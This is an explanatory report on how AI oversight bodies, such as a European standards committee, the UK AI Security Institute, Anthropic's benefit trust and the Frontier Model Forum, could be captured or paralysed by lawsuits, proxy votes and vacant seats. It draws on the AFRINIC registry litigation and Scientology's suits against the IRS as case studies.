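# How AI oversight bodies could be captured through lawsuits and bought votes

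## What are AI oversight bodies, and what does it mean to capture one?

An AI oversight body is any organisation, public or private, that sets, checks or enforces limits on how people develop or use artificial intelligence. Legislatures write the broad laws, but smaller organisations handle much of the detail: committees that draft technical standards, government institutes that test new models, trusts and nonprofits that choose the directors of AI companies, and forums where the companies work out good practice. Capture means gaining lasting control or decisive influence over such a body, so that it serves one party's interest instead of its stated purpose.

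All these bodies depend on rules about who may join, who votes and how leaders take office. A party with enough money can use those rules against the body by suing, collecting votes or keeping board seats empty. Lawsuits and disputed proxy votes left AFRINIC, the organisation that hands out internet addresses in Africa, without a working board for years. The AI bodies described below all date from the 2020s, so determined opponents have tested few of their rules yet.

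### Four kinds of body

The European Union's AI Act states its requirements for AI products in broad terms and leaves the technical detail to standards. Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up together, writes those standards. Once the EU cites a JTC 21 document, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a product that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. A company that gets its preferred wording into the text can therefore turn its existing practices into what the law expects. Delaying the standards gives companies an argument for postponing their legal duties, but also deprives them of the easiest way to prove that they comply. The work was already under time pressure in October 2025, when the two organisations' technical boards adopted exceptional measures to speed it up, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and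 CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

Companies have no votes of their own in JTC 21. CEN's published procedure for joint committees gives each country one vote and admits European organisations only as observers. A company has to work through a national committee. ILNAS's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) describes one such committee, a Luxembourg commission that gives the country's firms access to the European work.

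The UK AI Security Institute, an oversight body within the British government, tests leading AI systems before their public release and informs policymakers about what the systems can do. It is now part of the Cabinet Office because its former parent, the *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, ceased to exist in 2026. The government announces the institute's senior appointments (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026) and funds it, including an additional £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). An AI company would gain if the institute became more lenient, because a mild test result reassures customers and ministers. The company could also gain if the institute's work stalled, because it would then have no outside findings to answer before a launch.

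Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. It went public in November 2026 (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a single share, held by the co-founders' company, that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A nonprofit has a comparable role overseeing OpenAI. The people who gain from capturing a trust of this kind may be inside the company. Executives or investors who find the directors elected by the trust too cautious would prefer compliant trustees, or no trustees. A rival might be satisfied if lawsuits tied up the board.

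The Frontier Model Forum describes itself in *Our mission* as an industry-supported nonprofit that identifies best practices for the safety and security of the most advanced models, supports standards, and helps companies and governments share information. Its member firms run it openly, so industry influence alone would not count as capture. The forum would be captured if one or a few firms turned it against the other members or its safety purpose, for instance by getting their own weak practice adopted as a best practice. If the forum stalled, the firms with the poorest practices would avoid unfavorable comparison with the others.

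Appointments, votes, money and courts work differently in each case.

| Body | Who leads it or picks its leaders | Who votes | Who pays | Which courts can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (standards committee) | The Danish standards body holds the secretariat, according to CEN-CENELEC | National standards bodies, one vote per country in the committee | National members and the European Commission; companies pay for their own experts | Belgian courts; EU courts for the Commission's decision to cite a standard |
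| AI Security Institute (government institute) | The government | Nobody | UK taxpayers | British courts, through judicial review |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (trust over a lab) | Existing trustees choose new ones, in consultation with Anthropic | The trustees, for a majority of the company's board | Investors and customers fund the company | Delaware courts |
| Frontier Model Forum (industry forum) | An operating board of member firms' representatives oversees the executive director | Member firms, through that board | Member firms, through fees | US courts |

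### Capture and paralysis

A captured oversight body still meets and publishes standards or test results, but it works for somebody else, and outsiders who have not noticed the change continue to trust what it publishes. A paralyzed body, by contrast, still exists but cannot decide or act, and nobody has to control it.

Whether a company would rather control an oversight body or stop it from working depends on what happens when the body doesn't act. A drug maker cannot sell a new medicine until the regulator approves it, so a regulator that cannot act keeps the applicant's product off the market. None of the four AI bodies above issues a licence that a developer must hold before selling a model. Where work goes ahead unless someone objects, a company that only wants to delay oversight gains about as much from a body that cannot meet as from one it controls.

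Paralysis is also usually easier to achieve than control. Suppose a board has nine seats and a quorum of six, meaning at least six directors must take part for a decision to be valid. Five loyal directors would win any vote, but the other four could prevent the vote by staying away. Secure control therefore takes six directors, whom an attacker must find, get elected and keep loyal. Stopping the board takes only four empty seats, and seats can fall empty without an attacker as terms run out. Lichtenberg noted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) that one of the five seats on Anthropic's trust was empty in October 2026.

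Rules that require several approvals also favour opponents, who can block or delay a proposal by winning just one of the votes. Under CEN's published procedure, most new projects in JTC 21 need a simple majority in the committee and then approval from two technical boards, one at CEN and one at CENELEC. If the vote fails in either organisation, the project waits until the boards reach a final decision.

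Paralysing an oversight body does not give a company a favourable standard or a reassuring test report. Because everyone can see that the body has stopped working, a government may also lose patience and give the job to a stronger one. A company that needs a particular wording has to try to capture the body instead, which costs more.

### Lawsuits, votes and blocked appointments

Suppose that an association of 1,000 members elects the board of nine, and that about 150 of them usually vote.

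A company that wants control of the board can enrol its staff and suppliers as members just before the election, which is called membership packing. It can also collect proxies, which are written authorities that let one person cast another member's vote. Associations allow proxies so that people who cannot attend still have a say, but where most members don't vote, anyone willing to collect proxies can gain a large number of unused votes. With proxies from 151 members who normally ignore the election, or 15% of the membership, the company outvotes all the regular voters combined and can take every seat. If it gives those members money or another benefit in return, it is buying votes.

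The company could instead sue, claiming that the membership list is faulty, and ask for an injunction, a court order to do or not do something. Judges often grant injunctions before they decide who is right, to keep things as they are until the trial. If the injunction halts the election, the directors' terms expire one after another, unless the association's rules let them stay until they are replaced. Once fewer than six directors remain, the board has no quorum, so it cannot validly approve a budget and may be unable to call the election that would fill the empty seats.

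Courts have two heavier remedies for an organisation in that state. In a receivership, a court-appointed person takes control, usually to protect the organisation's assets or restore its management. This can rescue an association, but the receiver answers to the court, not the members. In a winding-up, the court closes the company, and whatever is left after its debts are paid goes to those entitled to it. Even a pending winding-up petition can help an attacker, because it gives staff a reason to look for other jobs and partners a reason to wait before signing anything.

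Blocking appointments may not require voters or a judge. Whoever is responsible for filling a seat can leave it open, and if several people must agree on a candidate, any of them can refuse to agree. This method also works on bodies that the others can't affect. For example, the AI Security Institute has no elections to pack, but a government could leave its senior posts vacant.

### How this differs from regulatory capture as usually studied

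The modern theory of capture goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry has a few members with a great deal at stake, so it organises easily, while each member of the public loses too little to bother learning about a regulation. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" and that political scientists had described captured agencies before him. They also find that "as a rule" overstates the power of business, which often fails to stop regulation it opposes.

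ProMarket (2021), summarising Stigler, lists lobbying, campaign finance and jobs for politicians after they leave office as means of influence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three conditions that make capture more likely, all of which the AI industry meets: fast innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in few hands. Under the British package that raised the AI Security Institute's budget, OpenAI and Anthropic will support a new government biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to HM Treasury. This is the kind of tie these writers study. It is not evidence of capture, but a laboratory that relies on such credits has a reason to stay on good terms with the donors.

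Lawsuits, votes and blocked appointments change who is in charge, or whether anyone is, whereas lobbying, hiring and funding change what those people know or want. The two kinds of capture therefore need different defences. A ban on taking industry jobs for two years after leaving office does not prevent the use of 151 proxies, and the Frontier Model Forum's statement that it does not lobby does not show whether one member could dominate its board. The older literature is also mainly about the state, but three of the four bodies above are private. Their powers come from statutes, contracts or share terms, which a court can interpret and a majority can sometimes amend.

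The two kinds of methods overlap. A company that pays for a member's travel, fees and staff time may be supporting the body's work or gathering votes.

### Telling an attack from accountability

Lawsuits and voter organising are also the ordinary ways for members to remove bad leaders. If a board stopped publishing accounts and kept postponing elections, its critics would recruit new members, gather proxies from distant members, and ask a judge to order a vote. On paper, these steps look like the attack in the example above. Rules that made them impossible would entrench the board, so that neither members nor the public could remove it, and an entrenched board may itself be serving a single interest.

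The methods alone therefore don't show whether a campaign is an attack or an honest challenge. Four features of a campaign help to tell the two apart, though each can have an innocent explanation.

Paid votes are the strongest sign of capture. Covering the travel costs of members from poor countries is common and harmless, but a benefit is payment for a vote if it depends on how the member votes or on the member handing over their proxy. The result then reflects the payer's budget and is weak evidence of what members think of the board.

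Hidden backers are weaker evidence, because a small firm may have good reason to fear a board that controls something it needs, and may want to stay anonymous. That fear justifies hiding its name from the board, but it doesn't justify a campaign's refusal to tell a judge or an independent election officer who is paying for it.

The newcomers' behaviour outside the contested vote is also evidence. People who care about a standards committee comment on drafts, attend routine meetings and keep their membership after the election. A block of members who join in the same month, vote once and disappear probably joined to serve someone else's purpose. But plenty of honest people first join an organisation because one decision has hurt them, so this pattern is weak evidence on its own.

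When assessing a lawsuit, it helps to ask what the claimant would gain even if it lost. A member who wants a fair election needs a judgment soon, so one would expect them to request an early hearing and be willing to settle if the board offers a proper vote. A party that profits from delay benefits even if the court dismisses the case three years later, so it has reason to file overlapping claims, appeal minor rulings and refuse an offer of what it asked for. Courts and outsiders can observe much of this conduct without guessing at motives.

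An attacker can still have a good legal case. The membership list may be faulty, or the board may have broken its own rules, and a court should then correct the problem no matter who is suing. The board cannot apply the test itself. Directors facing removal have a strong incentive to conclude that someone is secretly paying their critics, so the judgement has to come from someone whose seat is not at stake.

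## How did lawsuits and disputed proxy votes disable Africa's internet registry?

The African Network Information Centre, or AFRINIC, had no working board from 2022 until September 2025. In that period a court put it in receivership, and its first attempt at an election collapsed over disputed powers of attorney. Its main opponent in court was one of its members, Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company controlled by the Chinese entrepreneur Lu Heng. AFRINIC resembles the private AI oversight bodies described above in that it is small and depends on bylaws that nobody had tested against a determined opponent.

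### Why the addresses were worth a fight

Networks find each other on the internet using numbers called IP addresses. Five regional internet registries hand out these addresses to network operators and keep the public record of who holds which block. AFRINIC has done this for Africa and the Indian Ocean since 2005, when it was recognized by ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the supply of addresses worldwide. AFRINIC is a Mauritian company with members instead of shareholders. It serves a whole continent, but Barhoumi, Yara and colleagues (2026) point out in *AfriNIC* that it is subject to ordinary Mauritian company law and has no international immunity.

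IPv4, the older internet address format, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses. Registries used to give blocks of them to any operator that could show a need. A newer format, IPv6, offers a practically unlimited supply, but operators were slow to pay for the switch and kept using IPv4 as it ran out. According to Barhoumi and colleagues, holders then began to trade addresses, prices rose, and investors acquired blocks to make money rather than to run networks.

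Cloud Innovation received 6,291,456 addresses from AFRINIC in four blocks, the first in July 2013 and the rest over the next three years, according to CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry*, an opinion article by the consultant Emmanuel Vitus. AFRINIC itself had 6.9 million unused IPv4 addresses in September 2021. Every $10 in the market price of an address adds about $63 million to the value of Cloud Innovation's holding. To raise that much from its roughly 2,400 members, AFRINIC would have to charge each about $26,000. Cloud Innovation could therefore spend heavily on lawyers and still profit if it kept the addresses, whereas AFRINIC could only win back addresses to hand out to others.

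Critics object to where the addresses went as well as how many there were. Another opinion piece, CircleID's *More Than 80% of AfriNIC Addresses Detected Outside Africa*, links Cloud Innovation to 81% of the AFRINIC addresses that measurements found in use on other continents. Whether this was a breach depends on what the company's contract with AFRINIC allows.

### Nine requests for an injunction

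On 10 March 2021 AFRINIC wrote to Cloud Innovation alleging a breach of the Registration Service Agreement, the contract under which members hold addresses, and gave it 30 days to respond. A year later, AFRINIC (2022) still maintained that the breach was continuing. Cloud Innovation went to court within two weeks of the letter. A judge of the Supreme Court of Mauritius later reviewed the whole series of court applications in *Cloud Innovation Ltd v African Network Information Centre (AFRINIC) Ltd* (2022). The main ones are listed below.

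| Application (2021) | What prompted it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | AFRINIC's breach letter | A judge barred AFRINIC from ending the membership on 29 March, but set the order aside on 7 July |
| 8 July | The loss of that order | A judge refused to suspend the ruling |
| 10 July | A board vote on 8 July to end the membership | A judge refused, partly because Cloud Innovation had left out material facts |
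| 13 July | The same board vote | A judge granted an injunction, then lifted it on 15 July when AFRINIC promised to comply |
| 3 and 6 September | A letter from AFRINIC alleging illegal gambling, streaming and pornography sites on the addresses | Cloud Innovation withdrew the first request; the second produced no interim order |
| 26 and 30 November | AFRINIC's withdrawal of its July promise | Judges refused both |
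| 3 December | A letter from AFRINIC announcing an end to services by 31 December | A judge barred AFRINIC from ending the membership until the courts had settled the dispute |

Most of these requests failed, but Cloud Innovation only needed an order in force whenever AFRINIC was about to act, and it got one in March, July and December.

Besides seeking injunctions, Cloud Innovation asked the court in May 2021 to enter it on AFRINIC's register of members and award it $1.8 billion in compensation, or about $286 for every address the company held. In August it sued for defamation, seeking another $80 million. In September it asked permission to seize all 6.9 million of AFRINIC's unused addresses, but a judge refused within days.

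AFRINIC also lost access to its bank accounts for a few months, the Sysadmin Journal reported. A claimant who fears that a defendant will have no money left to pay can ask a court to freeze its accounts before trial, which is called an attachment. John Curran, who heads the North American registry, wrote in a comment on a post by the Internet Governance Project, a research group, that a judge had ordered the freeze after hearing only one side. In July 2021 Cloud Innovation asked a court to confirm an attachment, but failed because it had not properly authorised its attorney to seek one. By then AFRINIC had lost access to the money it needed to pay staff and defend several lawsuits, although no court had ruled on what it owed.

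AFRINIC's lawyers counted the December application as the ninth request for interim relief and asked the court to throw it out as an abuse of process. They argued that Cloud Innovation kept repackaging one demand and had moved to a different division of the court after losing in the first. In July 2022 the judge disagreed, finding that something new had happened before each application and that no court had yet decided the underlying dispute. She also recorded that AFRINIC's board had voted to end the membership the day after the first injunction fell, and that AFRINIC had then failed to comply with the order of 13 July. *Update on ruling by Supreme Court of Mauritius* (Lu, 2022) presented the decision as a victory over AFRINIC's "numerous attempts to block access to justice".

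That ruling makes it hard to call this series of cases simply an attack. Cloud Innovation's lawyers told the judge that they wanted a full trial and that AFRINIC was using procedural objections to avoid one. But from December 2021, delay did Cloud Innovation little harm, because the injunction let it keep its membership and addresses for as long as the case lasted. Meanwhile, AFRINIC had to keep paying lawyers to defend a decision it could not carry out.

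### Nobody left to instruct the lawyers

AFRINIC's board shrank because directors serve three-year terms and the elections to replace them stopped. The members last held an annual meeting in June 2022. Barhoumi and colleagues blame Cloud Innovation's lawsuits for blocking the elections, as does the Internet Governance Project (2025) in a later post. But Cloud Innovation was not the only litigant. Another commenter on the research group's earlier post disclosed that his company, Crystal Web, had applied for a "significant injunction" against AFRINIC.

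AFRINIC's chief executive left in November 2022, and nobody replaced him. By September 2023 the registry had four directors, one short of the five its bylaws required for a quorum. One of the four, Benjamin Eshun, had anticipated the shortage. In the Supreme Court of Mauritius' *Benjamin Adzenyamebeye Eshun v African Network Information Centre (AfriNIC) Ltd* (2023), he asked a judge to appoint three more directors from a list that the nomination committee had approved. Those appointments would have given the board a quorum.

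In March 2023, Cloud Innovation asked the court to appoint a receiver for AFRINIC. It also asked the court to forbid AFRINIC from moving abroad, merging or handing over management control. AFRINIC's lawyers objected that Cloud Innovation should first deposit $100,000 to cover costs, that it was not a member in the sense company law requires, and that it had caused the crisis it was asking the court to fix.

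The court never finished hearing those objections. According to the Supreme Court of Mauritius' *African Network Information Centre (AfriNIC) Ltd v Cloud Innovation Ltd & Anor* (2024), AFRINIC's counsel was cross-examining a witness on 11 September 2023 when Cloud Innovation's counsel argued that AFRINIC's lawyers had no right to be there, because only a valid board could hire them and AFRINIC had none. AFRINIC's lawyers produced a board resolution from August 2021, but the judge found it out of date and excluded them from the case that day.

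The next morning AFRINIC's head of stakeholder development asked to speak for the staff, but the judge told him he needed a board resolution to do so. She then heard Cloud Innovation's counsel and appointed the official receiver, a public officer. She gave the receiver six months to hold an election and have a chief executive appointed.

The lack of a quorum gave Cloud Innovation its grounds for a receivership. It also left AFRINIC without the working board it would have needed to oppose the receivership and argue that someone else had disabled the board.

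Eshun tried to appeal on AFRINIC's behalf, which made matters worse. According to Cloud Innovation, filing the appeal automatically suspended the receivership, so the receiver had no powers until the appeal was heard more than a year later. In October 2024 the appeal judges ruled that Eshun had not been a director when he filed. Under the bylaws, a director's term ended at the annual meeting held around the third anniversary of the election. AFRINIC's counsel argued that Eshun stayed in office because no meeting had taken place, but the judges held that his term had run out in September 2023, by the last date on which AFRINIC could lawfully have held the meeting. They added that one director could not have acted alone anyway, and that the 2021 resolution had left future lawsuits to the chief executive, which AFRINIC no longer had.

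Both sides had now lost a major ruling over missing authorisation. Cloud Innovation lost its first injunction in July 2021 because it had not properly appointed anyone to give evidence on its behalf. But Cloud Innovation had directors who could correct the paperwork and file again within days, while AFRINIC had no directors who could do the same. The appeal judges restored the receivership and called a new board a matter of "utmost urgency". They allowed two months for the election, but AFRINIC did not get its new board for almost eleven months.

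### The June 2025 election

Another court application led to the first receiver's removal. By 2025 the accountant Gowtamsingh Dabee held the post and chose British barristers to form the committee that vetted candidates. Online voting was due to open in June.

Cloud Innovation's legal status then became an issue in the election. AFRINIC has about 2,400 resource members, the organisations that hold addresses and elect the board. It also has a much smaller class of registered members, whom company law treats as members of the company itself. In April 2025 the government's company register listed Cloud Innovation as a registered member. Two members of the nominations committee had earlier issued an opinion supporting the listing. The Internet Governance Project wrote that the listing effectively gave Cloud Innovation a part in AFRINIC's governing board.

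The Tanzanian Internet Service Providers Association obtained a temporary injunction that delayed the vote, citing doubts about the voting rights of some members who had joined after September 2023. ICANN then asked the court to order an immediate replacement of the nominations committee. On 19 June the judge dismissed both challenges. She held that ICANN had no standing and that its demand went against the receivership's purpose of giving AFRINIC a board. She also found that AFRINIC and the receiver were not to blame for the register entry, because the registrar of companies had made it without waiting for the formalities. ICANN's general counsel still called the outcome a success because the judge had told the receiver to inform members that the entry was a mistake.

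In-person voting took place in Mauritius on 23 June. AFRINIC's bylaws let one member carry proxies for at most five others, but the receiver's election rules also let anyone holding powers of attorney, documents authorising one person to act for another, vote for any number of members. ICANN's chief executive complained about this two days after the in-person vote (Lindqvist (2025), in *Concerning Allegations Regarding AFRINIC's Board of Directors' Election*). A power of attorney works the same way as a proxy in an election, so the limit of five no longer had any effect.

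ISPA (2025), South Africa's association of internet service providers, reported that people arrived with more than 800 powers of attorney. One member's representative came to vote and learned that somebody had already cast the member's vote, using a power of attorney the member had never given. ISPA's lawyer filed a criminal complaint that evening. Lindqvist passed on similar reports and asked the receiver whether he knew of any documents that the Number Resource Society, an advocacy group linked to Lu, or anyone else had obtained by fraud. These were allegations and questions, and neither ISPA nor ICANN claimed that all the documents were false.

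ISPA was not neutral, because it had recommended its own list of candidates. But BTW Media, a news site that consistently argues Cloud Innovation's case, agreed on the scale, reporting that one delegate carried more than 800 proxies and that AFRINIC had fewer than 2,400 eligible members. ISPA's later *AFRINIC Crisis Update for Stakeholders* (2025) put the share held by one unnamed party at "nearly half" of all members. Eight hundred out of 2,400 is a third, so the higher figure needs better evidence.

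When AFRINIC repeated the election in September, slightly over 500 of its 2,430 members took part, according to Mwendwa Kivuva's opinion article *AFRINIC Finally Elects a New Board* (CircleID, 2025). At that turnout, anyone voting 800 powers of attorney as a block, about a third of the membership, would have filled every seat.

The chair of the nominations committee suspended the vote late on 23 June. Two days later, the receiver announced that counting had continued, but he annulled the election that evening after objections from ISPA, ICANN and the Mauritian government. He said he was protecting the "unquestionable legitimacy" of AFRINIC (Moyo, 2025, *AFRINIC slammed for controversial board election*).

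On the other side of the dispute, Number Resource Limited, a company that said it represented many of the voters, complained that the suspension had kept hundreds of members from voting over a question about one proxy. BTW Media (2025) reported the complaint and described the powers of attorney as duly notarised. The annulment took votes away from innocent members if most of the documents were genuine, but certifying the result could have handed the board to forgers if many were fake. The receiver could not quickly find out which was true, because his rules had not required anyone to check with the members beforehand.

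That weakness helps an attacker even if the fraudulent votes are caught. An attacker who wants control of AFRINIC needs the disputed votes to count, but one who only wants to keep it without a board just needs to raise enough doubt to get the election cancelled.

### The September rerun

The court gave the receiver until 30 September to try again. He banned proxies and powers of attorney and moved all voting online. Each member named one voter on a form, and AFRINIC notified all of that member's registered contacts so they could object. It then tried to confirm the choice directly and published the full list of voters two weeks before the election. According to the notice above AFRINIC's *Final Voters Register* (2025), voters also had to submit a photo for an identity check.

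These steps addressed what had gone wrong in June. Before the election, members could check who would be voting in their name, while an objection could still make a difference. AFRINIC reported that nobody had found a discrepancy in the provisional list.

The members voted from 10 to 12 September, and AFRINIC (2025) announced the new directors. They included Emmanuel Adewale Adedokun, who now chairs the board and had been on the list that Eshun gave the court more than two years earlier. According to Kivuva, every candidate ISPA had recommended in June won. South Africa has more members than any other country in the region, so this may simply reflect how members voted. But the group that had pressed hardest for annulment also got the board it wanted, which gives Cloud Innovation's supporters some reason for suspicion.

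### The register and the winding-up petition

In July 2025, about two weeks after the annulment, Cloud Innovation asked the court to wind up AFRINIC. According to AFRINIC's *Communiqué* (2025), Cloud Innovation wanted to choose the liquidator. It argued that, with the election annulled, only a court-supervised handover could protect the networks that rely on the registry. ISPA feared that liquidation would put AFRINIC's unassigned addresses at risk or tie them up in litigation, forcing African operators to lease addresses from brokers.

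Within days, the Mauritian prime minister announced an investigation of AFRINIC as a "declared company", a status that protects it from being wound up while an inspector works. The inquiry covers both the petition and the legal steps that led to the receivership.

The petition is still pending. In May 2026 the court allowed ICANN to join the case as a party, according to AFRINIC (2026). On the same day it issued an interim order against Cloud Innovation over a statement by its subsidiary Larus. AFRINIC said the statement falsely claimed that the court had approved leasing out AFRINIC addresses. Vitus reports that the court later reinstated the petition, over objections from AFRINIC and ICANN, after Cloud Innovation's lawyer explained why he had missed an earlier sitting. A judge whom Vitus does not name expects the petition back in court in February 2027, but Vitus found no published order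 setting the date.

The dispute over the company register has also resumed. Cloud Innovation relies on an order of 11 June 2025 that required AFRINIC to add it to the register of members and the registrar to make the matching entry. AFRINIC's receiver had promised in writing to do so within 15 days. The entry appeared in May 2026 and disappeared nine days later, according to BTW Media (2026). Cloud Innovation moved to enforce the order in October, and a new entry dated 9 October followed. On 29 October the receiver demanded that the registrar remove it.

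AFRINIC relies on the ruling of 19 June 2025, in which the judge described Cloud Innovation as only a resource member. *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register* (Nkosi, 2026) sets out both sides' arguments but draws mostly on Cloud Innovation's documents. According to those documents, the order of 11 June is explicit, and AFRINIC has to explain why the 19 June ruling, given orally in another case, should prevail. In early December Cloud Innovation was still citing an official extract that listed it as a member (Williams, 2026, *Cloud Innovation says Mauritius register lists it as AFRINIC member*). Membership under company law can carry the power to vote and appoint directors, so a favourable ruling might give Cloud Innovation influence over AFRINIC that no election could take away.

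AFRINIC is working again but has not fully regained control of itself. It held a public policy meeting in Cape Town in November 2026, with six draft policies on the agenda (Tredger, 2026, *AFRINIC shapes Africa's connectivity blueprint in Cape Town*). The receiver and the board told members in a joint statement that he had applied on 8 October 2025 to end the receivership. A year later he was still acting for AFRINIC alongside the directors its members had elected.

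### Contract rights or lawfare?

Cloud Innovation says it was defending a contract against a failing registry, and some of the record supports this. Before any court had decided whether there was a breach, AFRINIC tried to take away addresses that the company's business depended on, and a judge found Cloud Innovation's repeated court applications justified. By 2023 AFRINIC had no lawful board, and somebody had to ask a court to intervene.

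Critics call the same events lawfare, the use of lawsuits to wear an opponent down. AFRINIC describes the proceedings as "frivolous and vexatious", which is hard to reconcile with the 2022 ruling, at least for the application the judge was considering. The critics have a stronger argument in the overall pattern. Cloud Innovation claimed sums that could have bankrupted the registry, tried to seize its unused stock, applied for a receiver and then petitioned for liquidation. These steps went beyond what the company needed to keep its own addresses, which an injunction already protected.

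The Internet Governance Project goes further, alleging that Lu's Number Resource Society campaigned to sway, "and sometimes buy", votes at AFRINIC and at APNIC, the registry for the Asia-Pacific region. It gives no example of a payment. The evidence that AFRINIC was paralysed is far stronger than the evidence that anyone bought votes to capture it.

AFRINIC also had problems before the lawsuits began. The research group dates the registry's internal corruption problems to about 2019, two years before the breach letter. The bylaws made things worse because they set a quorum of five but didn't say who could act or hire a lawyer once the board fell below it.

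The same group nevertheless argued in 2023 that the receivership showed private governance working, a way of thinking closely associated with the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller. The group said a court had stepped in as a safeguard, preserved the company's assets and ordered an election under AFRINIC's own rules, while the registry's services continued "uninterrupted". The September 2025 election partly supports this, because the members did choose a new board and no government took over the registry. But the court had allowed six months for the election, and it took two years. Kivuva wrote that some members had waited months for service because of the disruption. The receivership also produced the election rules that allowed unlimited powers of attorney, and AFRINIC needed a government investigation to shield it from liquidation in the meantime.

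Smart Africa, an alliance of African states, has instead proposed giving a council of government regulators authority over AFRINIC, and ICANN signed a memorandum supporting the project. Barhoumi and colleagues report that Mueller also objects to this, arguing that the internet community would never accept such oversight of the European registry if it got into the same trouble.

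## How can lawsuits stop an oversight body from working?

A plaintiff who only wants to slow or stop an oversight body can succeed without winning in court. The defendant has to spend money and time on a lawsuit from the day it arrives, while the court may take years to decide whether the claim has merit. Cloud Innovation, for example, lost most of its requests for injunctions against AFRINIC and still kept its IP addresses.

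### Harm before any judgment

An injunction does the most direct harm. Before granting one, a US federal judge considers whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether it would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair, which side the decision would hurt more, and what the public interest requires. The judge may have only a few days and a thin record, yet the order can last until the trial. The plaintiff usually has to put up money to compensate the defendant if the order was wrong. This protects a business better than an oversight body, because a standards committee that publishes a year late has no lost revenue to claim.

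Losing access to its bank accounts can stop a body even faster, as AFRINIC found in 2021. The danger depends on the country. English courts can freeze a defendant's assets before trial. But the US Supreme Court ruled in 1999 that federal judges generally cannot do so for a plaintiff seeking only damages, although state law sometimes allows it.

Legal bills build up more slowly. In the United States, each side normally pays its own lawyers, even if it wins. The New York Times reporter Douglas Frantz found in 1997 that the publisher of Time magazine had spent more than $7 million defending libel suits over an article about the Church of Scientology. A judge dismissed the church's suit, and a church member settled another in exchange for a corrective paragraph and no money. Few nonprofits could absorb a bill that a large publisher could.

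Each side in a US lawsuit can demand documents and testimony from the other. The oversight body's staff may spend months searching old emails. If members criticised a competitor's product in confidence, the competitor's lawyers may read their comments, and the members will be less candid next time.

Plaintiffs can also sue directors, employees and volunteers. In 1991 the Church of Scientology sued seventeen US tax officials personally, demanding $120 million. Insurance or legal immunity may spare defendants from paying, but an unpaid expert has little reason to stay on a committee if it means being sued.

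Members of an industry body face a further risk under US antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict trade. Each company in an illegal agreement can be liable for three times the total damage the agreement caused. Leaving the body is much cheaper than taking that risk, and each departure leaves fewer companies to share the costs.

### When losing every case still pays

Whether a campaign of lawsuits is worth the plaintiff's money depends mainly on four figures. The ones below are invented.

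| Quantity | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| The body's reserve | $2 million |
| The body's cost per suit | $400,000 |
| The plaintiff's cost per suit | $500,000 |
| Value to the plaintiff of a month's delay | $300,000 |

Suppose the body is about to publish a standard that would force the plaintiff to redesign a product. The plaintiff sues, and publication waits four months until a judge dismisses the case. The delay is worth 4 × $300,000 = $1.2 million, so after paying its lawyers the plaintiff is $700,000 better off for having sued and lost. A losing suit pays whenever

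months of delay × value of a month > plaintiff's cost per suit.

With these figures, any delay longer than about seven weeks is profitable.

A losing lawsuit is still profitable for the plaintiff if the loser must pay the winner's lawyers. The plaintiff's cost rises to $900,000, which leaves a profit of $300,000. The rule helps the oversight body more, which gets its $400,000 back and can afford to defend the next case.

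Without an injunction, the same suit might cause only a month's delay, because staff have to work on the defence. Each suit then costs the plaintiff $200,000 more than the delay is worth. But after five suits the body has spent its whole reserve and has to close. If a replacement takes a year to set up, the plaintiff gets 17 months of delay, worth $5.1 million, for $2.5 million in legal fees. All the profit comes from the closure, so the plan only makes sense if the plaintiff expects to outlast the body. If the body had a reserve of $7.2 million, the plaintiff would need 18 suits to close it and would only break even.

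Real plaintiffs may win some cases, which encourages suing, or have to pay penalties for misconduct, which discourages it. The oversight body may also give up long before its money runs out.

### Scientology and the US tax authority

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects US federal taxes, was in no danger of closing, but it still had reason to want a long series of lawsuits to end. In 1967 it withdrew the main Scientology church's tax exemption, arguing that the church was a business that enriched its officials. The church responded with more than 2,000 lawsuits, according to The Seattle Times' *Scientologists' Deal With IRS* (1997), though individual members seem to have filed most of them. Religion News Service, quoting the St. Petersburg Times, reported about 200 suits by the church and some 2,300 by Scientologists seeking tax deductions for their contributions. Frantz found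 that at one time more than 50 suits were pending against the IRS and its officials.

Courts repeatedly upheld the IRS's position. In October 1991, the Church of Scientology's leader, David Miscavige, met the IRS commissioner and, by the church's account, offered to end the lawsuits in exchange for tax exemptions. The commissioner set up a five-member group to negotiate, bypassing the division that normally handled exemptions. In June 1992 the US Claims Court ruled for the IRS in another Scientology case, but the talks continued. In October 1993 the IRS announced exemptions for about 150 Scientology organisations. The church paid $12.5 million and dropped its suits.

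The IRS (1997) explained that the church had provided "voluminous information" about its finances and operations, which showed that it existed for religious and charitable purposes. A senior official gave Frantz the same explanation but admitted that the dispute had used a lot of resources. Hubbard's death in 1986 had also weakened one of the IRS's main objections, that the church made him rich. And the IRS had its own misconduct to worry about, since some of its agents had tried to shut the church down and a court in Boston had criticised its methods in 1990.

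The church also pressured the IRS outside court. Its lawyers hired private investigators to look into the private lives of IRS officials, and the church financed a group of IRS whistleblowers whose work helped bring about congressional hearings.

The official explanation is still hard to accept in full. The negotiating group's chairman told the two analysts who reviewed the church's applications not to consider substantive matters, such as whether it was too commercial. The church's tax lawyer told Frantz that its operations had not changed. If she was right, either the IRS had misjudged the same facts for 25 years or it changed its position for some other reason. Nobody can separate the effect of the lawsuits from that of the investigators. But the suits gave the church something to trade, because it could offer to stop suing whether or not its claims had merit.

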